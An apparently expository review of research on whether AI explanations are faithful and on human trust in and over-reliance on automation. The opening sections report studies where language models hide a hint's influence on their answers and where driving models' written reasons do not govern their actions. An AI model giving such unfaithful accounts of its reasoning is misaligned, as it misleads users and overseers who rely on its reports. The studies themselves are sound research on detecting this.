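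Researchers can also test explanations by adding a hint to the question. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 language models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a user's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

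Many models write a long chain of thought that users may never see, followed by a short visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought, and in another 11.8% it did not acknowledge it at all. Someone who read only the visible answer would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

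Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and applied other tests, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of these chains of thought passed another test.

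They also generated many responses to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. When the hint was in the question's metadata, extra attempts made a mention only slightly more likely. The objection is a good reason to use the word "unfaithful" carefully, but if a doctor sees one explanation and it omits what decided the diagnosis, it hardly helps that another attempt might have included it.

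There is also evidence in favour of written reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. They showed a predictor, itself a language model, one patient and another model's diagnosis. The predictor then had to guess that model's diagnosis for a second patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

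(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, income, business and moral choices, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, so they contain some information that another model cannot supply. But 5% to 15% of the models' own explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong guess.

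Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on yes/no questions with both people and language models as judges, and the explanations improved the predictions of both. Reasons written after the answer helped the language models slightly more than a chain of thought did. This suggests that an explanation can be useful for prediction without recording how the model reached its answer. It may only show what the model tends to conclude about a subject.

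### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some recent driving models take camera images, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then output a path for the car. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns that the sentence may only explain the path after the fact rather than guide it, even though the model writes the sentence first.

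In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models by editing the text while keeping the images the same. For example, they might change "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measure how far the path moved. Because a model might react to any new wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They then compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras.

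In Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. On the same scale, changing the meaning had an average effect of about 3% in two other models, AutoVLA and ORION. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had an effect of about 16%, so these two models seem to need some text but depend little on what it means. Blanking the cameras is a harsh comparison because it removes the car's entire view of the road. Even a model that followed its text perfectly might move the path much less when the edit concerned a small movement.

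Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side its text had announced in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less often than expected by chance. This count may overstate the mismatch, because a bend in the road could outweigh a small nudge by the end of the path. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, although editing the text barely changed the path. Presumably the text and the path both followed from the same images and route instructions. Agreement between them therefore doesn't show that the text determined the path.

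*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite failure. Small changes to the images altered the actions of Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version, sometimes causing a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same.

Good answers about a scene do not guarantee good driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better did not predict more accurate paths, though a comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

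In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after extra training that rewarded good driving. The model's paths often improved even where its written reasons stayed the same or got worse.

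Foutter and colleagues built Pinocchio, a program that scores whether a driving model's text fits the images, whether each step in the text follows from the previous one, and whether the model's path carries out the stated manoeuvre. Using that score as a training reward raised consistency by 4% over the best existing method and by 18% over training on path errors alone. The model also responded 1.6 times as strongly when the researchers altered scenes to include rare situations. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it, because a model could compute its path in some other way and still write matching text.

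For now, passengers should treat such sentences as commentary. Crash investigators would learn more from recorded sensor data and control signals.

### Rudin's case for models people can read

In a 2019 paper, Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque models with explanations. Interpretable models include scorecards that add up points, short decision trees and formulas with a few meaningful inputs. In the loan example, the bank could print its whole model as a grid of income bands against debt bands. The applicant could find the right cell and see how a smaller debt would affect the decision.

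Rudin argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users do not know when, so they have to worry about errors in both the explanation and the model.

Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When each column of the data has a clear meaning, as in credit and criminal records, careful developers can often build a simple model that is as accurate as a complex one. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some US courts use. She expected such results to be common, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well,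 and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Companies that profit from secret models have little incentive to look for a simple one.

The argument that black-box models are more accurate than interpretable ones is strongest for images, speech and free text, where a single input means nothing by itself. A scorecard that assigns points to individual pixels, for example, could not drive a car. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as a typical beak when identifying a bird. This makes the final step readable, but a neural network still determines which parts count as similar, and how it does so can be obscure.

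Readable models can also be too complex to understand. A decision tree with 500 branches is faithful and completely open to inspection, but hardly anyone could follow it. Small differences in accuracy can also matter. If a complex model classified one more applicant in 100 correctly than a readable model did, a lender with a million applicants would make 10,000 fewer mistakes. The lender would have to weigh that gain against the mistakes that staff could catch more easily in the readable model.

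Rudin's case is therefore much stronger for credit scoring than for driving or reading scans. A lender that uses an opaque model should at least be able to show that it tried a readable one and found it worse.

### Checking the output instead of explaining it

Afroogh and 48 colleagues want to stop giving end users post-hoc explanations of complex models. They do not object to interpretable models, and they would keep attribution methods as tools for developers.

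Many post-hoc methods explain an opaque model with a simpler stand-in. According to one argument against this approach, if the stand-in matches the model completely, the model was never opaque and needed no explanation. If it does not, people need a third model to explain how the two are related, then a fourth, and so on.

The argument is too broad because it would apply equally to a city map. A map leaves out nearly everything, but people don't need a second map to explain it as long as they know roughly how accurate it is. Developers can likewise measure how often a stand-in disagrees with the model and publish the figure. The argument also doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which don't need a stand-in because the program runs the real model.

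Afroogh and colleagues' practical case is better. Doctors prescribed paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it worked. They want people to accept AI systems on the same basis, using standard tests, expert review panels, certification and records of past accuracy. Patients would then rely on a diagnostic program as they do on a prescription, because experts they already trust had checked it.

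Checks like those in aviation would help passengers more than borrowers who have been refused a loan. Afroogh and colleagues also hold that an always accurate system would need no explanation in practice. But a borrower whom the bank had correctly refused would still want to know that paying off €6,000 of debt would get the loan approved.

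## How people come to trust automation and why they over-rely on it

People can trust a machine because experts have tested and certified it. Those who use it every day can also watch how it performs, learn something about how it works and consider what its makers built it for. Lee and See call these three bases of trust performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods seem to suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it for that. A nurse might trust a delivery robot because it has brought every tray on time this month (performance), because she knows it stops when its sensors detect an obstacle (process), or because the hospital bought it for this kind of ward (purpose).

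Trust is fragile when it has only one basis and steadier when it has several. If the nurse knows only the robot's record, a single lost tray undermines her only reason to trust it. People also use one basis to fill gaps in another. After a good month, the nurse may infer that the robot's methods are sound, though they may not be.

Muir and Moray (1996) found that trust in automation can begin with faith. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had a high degree of faith in it before they had seen how it performed. Some researchers had expected faith to come last, after predictable behaviour, as it does between romantic partners. A company's account of its product may therefore matter most when users have the least experience to check it against. Explanations mostly add information about how a system works, and users may have decided whether to trust it on other grounds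 before they read one.

*Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 127 experiments to explain why trust varies, and distinguishes three kinds. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines, which differs with culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task, the workload and the risk. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about a particular system, first from its reputation and then from using it.

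There is only poor evidence that trusting personalities cause over-reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one of them, a financial cooperation game, people with more situational trust followed advice more often, but people with a stronger general tendency to trust followed it less. In another, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in how far dermatologists relied on a program.

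### How trust falls and recovers

Trust has inertia. Lee and See describe experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in which faults lowered operators' trust gradually, and trust also took time to return. A simple equation describes this pattern:

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

T is the present level of trust, T* is the level at which it would settle if the machine kept performing as it does now, and τ, the time constant, sets how slowly trust adjusts. If trust stands at 80 out of 100 and a lasting fault would eventually bring it down to 40, it will be about 55 after one time constant and about 45 after two. During that time the operator trusts the machine too much, and after a repair the same delay leaves the operator trusting it too little.

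*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that an automated aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did, whereas the equation treats gains and losses alike. In the experiment, 75 people memorised images and then tried 40 times to pick out one they had seen. Each time, they chose alone, received a recommendation from the aid and then made a final choice.

It can be reasonable for one failure to change a user's trust in an aid far more than one success, at least until the user has seen enough answers to estimate the error rate directly. Suppose a user thinks an aid is right either 99% or 80% of the time. A correct answer is only slightly more likely from the better aid (99% against 80%), so it is weak evidence of which one the user has. A wrong answer is 20 times as likely from the worse aid (20% against 1%), so it is much stronger evidence.

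Early failures can cause a lasting loss of trust. Lee and See report that when a system started out unreliable, people continued to trust and use it less even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result from an experiment with 116 people. Those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do.

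Distrust of automation can sustain itself, because people who distrust a controller switch it off and then never see it working well. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to use automation nearly all the time and another to do everything by hand. This feedback loop is weaker for advice, which people can watch without following, and when people keep using the system after a fault. In the simulated automated drives in *The more you know* (2019), malfunctions lowered trust only temporarily, and error-free driving restored it.

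People's trust in automation also depends on which mistakes it makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for spotting targets. When it made mistakes on easy targets, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult ones, where they most needed help. They seem to have assumed that an aid that misses easy targets can't be good at finding harder ones. That inference is more sensible for a colleague than for a machine, because a machine may find different things difficult than a person does. For example, a self-driving car that brakes for a shadow has failed at something drivers find easy, but that failure is weak evidence about how well it detects pedestrians at night.

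People tolerate faults they can predict. In studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large, constant error, because operators could learn to compensate for the constant one. This supports telling supervisors exactly where a system performs badly, even if the list is long.

### Watching less as the machine fails less

Complacency is the reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked. In the standard laboratory test, participants in a flight simulator steer and manage fuel by hand while automation monitors the engine gauges. The automation occasionally misses an engine fault, which the participants have to catch. When the automation was highly reliable, participants doing all of these tasks often missed the faults too. In a separate study, people whose only job was to monitor caught almost every failure. According to Lee and See,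 repeating the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and with rarer faults gave the same result.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects both experts and novices, and practice alone does not remove it.

Some researchers object that an operator who misses a fault may have been monitoring sensibly. Looking at a gauge takes time from other work, so it is worthwhile only if

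p × L > c

where p is the chance that a fault has occurred since the last look, L is the loss that noticing it would prevent, and c is the cost of looking. If a fault would cost €10,000 and a look costs €1 in delayed work, the operator should look whenever p exceeds one in 10,000. Make the machine ten times as reliable and the operator should look about a tenth as often. Even the best possible schedule will miss some faults, or catch them late.

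The objection is sound, so a missed fault doesn't by itself prove complacency. But operators rarely know the true fault rate. They estimate it from experience, and a run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Five hundred uses without a fault are still compatible with a fault rate of about one in 170.

Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why monitoring is a poor job to give people. Designers of these plants left the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks that the designers could not automate.

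According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. That is too strong as a general rule, because people in the laboratory monitored well when they had nothing else to do, although a laboratory session is short compared with months of night shifts. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A bank employee who signs off hundreds of automated refusals could easily do so without taking in what they say.

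Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator's task is impossible, because the operator may have no standard for judging the computer's decisions. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only decide whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why that judgement should settle whether the computer is right.

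Taking over from a machine is also hard, partly because skills fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching a machine may control the process as clumsily as a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than average. In some plants, manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do this. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the most investment in training.

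### When a suggestion replaces the search for evidence

People can over-rely on an automated system even when they are watching it closely. In automation bias, people use the machine's suggestion in place of other evidence, which leads to two kinds of error. A loan officer commits an error of commission by refusing an applicant because the model flagged a high risk, although the payslips in the file show otherwise. The officer commits an error of omission by missing a forged payslip because the model raised no alert.

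Omissions may be harder to prevent. Romeo and Conti describe five experiments on finding objects in images, in which people had more trouble noticing that the program had missed a target than that it had raised a false alarm. People can check a false alarm by looking where the program pointed, but they have to search the whole image to find a target it missed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) traced omission and commission errors to partly different causes. Omission errors came from lapses in vigilance, so they are closely related to complacency. Commission errors came partly from failing to consider other information and partly from believing that the automated aid's judgement was superior.

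*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* similarly distinguishes between a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow the machine without checking readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The article likens the weak form to complacency and describes it as plausibly negligent. The distinction is useful in practice because putting the payslips next to the score would help an officer who had not looked at them, but might do little for one who had read them and still deferred to the model.

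Parasuraman and Manzey regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central, and Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably. Treating them as the same is convenient for a review, but it obscures cases like that of the officer who looked carefully and still deferred to the system.

Three of Romeo and Conti's 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, 124 police officers received recommendations while judging burglaries and other incidents, and tended to accept the recommendations that matched their own view. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias cannot explain why people express doubts about a program and then follow its wrong advice.

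The disagreement is partly about measurement. Most of the reviewed studies count agreement with incorrect advice as automation bias, but some participants would have made the same mistake without the advice. If an officer was already wrong and the program's advice matched that belief, the program did not cause the error, though it may have removed the last chance to catch it.

### Experience, workload and accountability

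Romeo and Conti conclude that professional expertise is the most consistent protection against wrong automated advice, because experts recognize it more often. Even so, specialists in several of the studies they reviewed still followed bad suggestions. Familiarity with automation, by contrast, can increase reliance on it. Lee and See cite a comparison in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

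Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In an aircraft-identification task with 9,000 participants, people who knew the least about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most struck the best balance between the two. Romeo and Conti attribute the middle group's over-reliance to overconfidence. If they are right, a short introductory course could make some employees less careful about following AI advice.

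Workload contributes to complacency by drawing attention away from the machine. It contributes to automation bias by making a suggestion harder to check, which can happen even when a person has only one task. One experiment with 40 people varied the time they had before and after the AI's suggestion. Their answers stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time after it, and they relied more on their own judgement when they had more time before it. The effect was weaker for spatial puzzles, perhaps because people could work out the answer for themselves.

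Studies disagree about whether accountability reduces over-reliance. Romeo and Conti say that its value lacks empirical support. They cite a hiring experiment in which stressing people's responsibility did not make them check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but warning them that the AI could be wrong did. Their review covers only work published since 2015, so it leaves out an earlier study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect probably depends a good deal on what people are accountable for, since a clerk whose manager counts completed files has a reason to check less.

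### Following a robot through smoke

Most of these accounts imply that people will hesitate to follow a machine they have just watched fail. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested this with a simulated fire. Each participant first followed a guide robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them well and the other half badly, for example by entering the wrong room and circling there. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants who came out found the robot pointing towards a back exit, away from the marked door they had entered through.

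All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette and colleagues then tested other robot failures on small additional groups. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

The result is striking, but 13 out of 13 people following a robot that had failed is still compatible with about one person in five refusing. Because everyone in both groups followed the robot, the experiment also could not show whether the earlier failure had weakened trust without changing what people did. Participants may have treated the robot as an authority, or assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. In the research group's earlier computer simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. This fits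 the idea that stress and time pressure made the difference, though a simulation differs from a smoky corridor in many other ways.

In *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner (2024) still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots that guide them out of a building. Wagner was one of the original experimenters, so this is not independent confirmation.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

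In other settings, people abandon a machine after seeing it err, even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In several of their experiments, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

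People's confidence in their own ability also affects how much they rely on automation. Lee and See report that a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and use more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, researchers based the automation on participants' own behaviour so that it performed exactly as well as they did, yet participants had more confidence in themselves.

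Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency and named it algorithm appreciation. They gave people identical advice on questions such as the weight of a stranger in a photograph, and said it came either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their answers less accurate.

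The two sets of findings are compatible. Most of Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had. The alternative to the algorithm also differed, and people may prefer a program's judgement to a stranger's while still preferring their own to both. Some researchers add that people trust machines with calculation and humans with social or moral judgement. Romeo and Conti doubt that this fully explains the difference, because doctors doing the same diagnostic task have shown both over-reliance and aversion.

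What people say about algorithms does not reliably predict whether they will rely on them. In one of Romeo and Conti's studies, radiologists rated advice lower when it supposedly came from an AI but relied on it anyway. Lee and See cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which people said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to disregard them than human ones.

Algorithm aversion complicates the case for transparency. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants accurate information about a model's errors, and in some conditions about their own larger errors, which led many of them to bet on the worse forecaster. A lender or hospital that publishes its system's mistakes could provoke the same reaction, unless it also shows how often people make mistakes on the same cases and users take that comparison seriously.

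## Whether explanations help people rely on a system correctly

An explanation should help people tell when to follow a system and when to override it. Testing this takes care, because someone who agrees with the system might have reached the same answer without it.

### Deciding twice

Researchers often measure how a system's advice changes people's decisions by having them decide twice. A participant studies a case and records an answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 used this kind of procedure.

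The most informative cases are those where a person's first answer conflicts with the advice and one of the two is right. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures for these cases. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their right answer when the advice was wrong. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

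Suppose an insurance employee sorts 100 claims into genuine and fraudulent with the help of a program. The employee's first answer is right in 70 cases, and the program is right in 80. The table shows how many of the employee's final answers are right when the program gives only its verdict and when it also gives an explanation.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
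|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the program right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Only the employee right | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| All cases | 100 | 76 | 78 |

With explanations, accuracy rises from 76% to 78%. Relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 80%, but relative self-reliance falls from 40% to 20%, so the employee catches half as many of the program's errors. The explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. Copying the program every time would have given 80% accuracy, and perfect judgement about when to switch would have given 90%.

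The employee in this example can't tell right advice from wrong advice. Without explanations, they switch to the program's answer in 12 of the 20 disagreements where it is right and in 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, which is 60% in both cases. With explanations, they switch in 80% of both. For anyone who switches at random, the two measures (how often they switch when the program is right and how often they don't when it is wrong) add up to about 100%, so only a higher total shows skill.

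Accuracy rose in the example only because the program was right in most of the disagreements. If the employee had been right in 20 of them and the program in 10, the same change in switching would have lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%.

It is debatable whether the employee who copies the program every time is relying on it too much. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. Judged by outcome, the employee over-relies whenever the program is wrong, but copying is a sensible strategy for someone who cannot tell when the program is wrong and knows that it is usually more accurate than they are. Even so, an insurer that employs this person to catch the program's errors gets no protection against those errors.

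Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's advice may lead them to think harder than usual or to defend that answer. It also differs from how many real systems work, since they show their advice immediately. Some researchers therefore show the advice from the start. They can still count how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but they cannot count how often the advice changed someone's mind.

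### What people report and what they do

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than recording their decisions case by case, but their answers can be misleading. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that even explanations with no useful content can increase trust.

Trust and behaviour can also change by different amounts. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of advice from AI. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), people's trust ratings fell modestly after they saw the AI make errors, and their reliance fell even less. In another study, by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024), higher risk lowered people's stated trust in the AI's advice more than their use of it. Two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule, but they give reason not to treat trust questionnaires as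 a measure of reliance.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust and behaviour among 208 people who used an AI program to check factual claims. Across all participants, those who trusted the program more also followed it more, with a correlation of 0.43, but the correlation was negative within each of the three experimental groups. Average trust did not differ detectably between the groups, so it is hard to see how both results can be right, and the study does not establish how closely trust and reliance are related.

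Confidence is no better a guide to accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph of text or a heat map of the parts of the puzzle that had most influenced the AI.

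| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students considerably more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence. It did not help them catch the AI's errors. In the puzzles that Cohen and colleagues analysed to test this, the students were right 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it still shows why a company should not judge an explanation by how confident its users feel.

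### How much explanations add to advice

In early experiments, people often made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that these improvements had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person and AI together. This weakens the evidence because, in that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, as it did for the insurance employee.

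Bansal and colleagues chose tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

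Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The insurance employee's results follow the same pattern, with 70 right answers alone and 76 or 78 with the program, which got 80 by itself. In the experiments, the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision rather than creating something, such as a text. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

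The most direct evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much participants' accuracy varies. But that difference includes the effect of the advice itself. People who received advice with explanations did better than those who received advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations.

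If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, advice with explanations would raise accuracy about six points above what people achieved alone, and the explanations would account for about one of those points.

Even that point is uncertain, because the gain from explanations was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. Haag rated each study for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants dropped after the experiment began. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.14. A small average benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

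The kind of explanation made no clear difference to accuracy. Feature attributions, such as bar charts of the inputs, improved it by 0.11 standard deviations and similar past cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiments give little reason to expect better decisions from counterfactuals than from bar charts, although a counterfactual may still be more useful to someone who wants to know how to get a loan next time.

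Most of the experiments Haag analyzed are compatible with roughly the same small gain from explanations. The results varied more than chance would explain, with an I² of 50%, but when Haag left out five unusual results, I² dropped to 15% and the average gain barely changed, at 0.10. Haag's conclusion that the effect depends heavily on the setting is therefore less well supported than it sounds, because the evidence for strong exceptions comes from a few experiments.

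The meta-analysis covers only tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. It also measures only accuracy, so part of the small gain could come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

### When explanations make people agree more

Researchers have to analyze right and wrong advice separately to find out where a gain in accuracy comes from. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant looked at photographs and specifications of 16 cars and decided whether each asking price was reasonable. A language model also gave a verdict on each price, and the researchers chose the cars so that its verdict was correct for 75% of them. Half of the participants also read the model's explanation.

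Explanations made participants about three percentage points more accurate. Participants accepted right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They accepted wrong advice 62.3% of the time with explanations and 60.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment did not show that explanations increased acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. Participants in every group were less accurate than the model alone.

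Mishra and colleagues also tested another form of transparency. Some participants saw three verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs, one on the specifications and one on both. The researchers chose cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the first two verdicts agreed, although a buyer might reasonably expect it to be more reliable when they did.

Participants treated agreement between the separate verdicts as confirmation anyway. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Ignoring the conflict did no harm here because conflict was no more informative than agreement. Participants had no way of knowing that, and they may well ignore conflict in a system where it is a real warning. Both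 verdicts also came from the same model, so two matching verdicts were weaker evidence than matching opinions from two independent appraisers.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied why people follow wrong advice. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. About half also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind the verdict. The researchers had altered some of the model's input so that the AI was right only half the time.

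On average, participants gave up one right answer because of wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers because of right advice, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. People who found the AI more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and people who held these views followed more wrong advice.

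However, among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views about responsibility, those who found it more transparent followed wrong advice less often. Transparency may help people examine advice but also give them reasons not to examine it. These findings about attitudes are only correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the charts but not the attitudes. The charts had a correlation of only about 0.1 with following wrong advice.

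Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, such as scorecards, for high-stakes decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether being able to read a model helps people use it, with models that predicted apartment prices in New York. Participants who saw a simple formula with few inputs were better at working out what the model would predict. But participants who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who could not, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

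This result shows that a readable model will not necessarily make its everyday users more alert to errors. Someone following the arithmetic of a formula may pay less attention to whether the apartment is unusual. The result does not refute Rudin's argument, which is partly about letting auditors and affected people inspect a model.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people over-rely on AI partly because checking its advice is not worth the effort. On their account, people weigh the effort of thinking a problem through against the benefits, though not necessarily consciously. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the gain from correcting it, exceeds the effort.

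Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each right answer, and checking the system's advice would reveal an error in one case out of five. Checking is then worth 10 cents on average. If it takes as much effort as the person would put in for 30 cents, they will skip it and accept the advice. An explanation makes checking worthwhile if it cuts that effort to 5 cents' worth, but not if it only gives them more to read.

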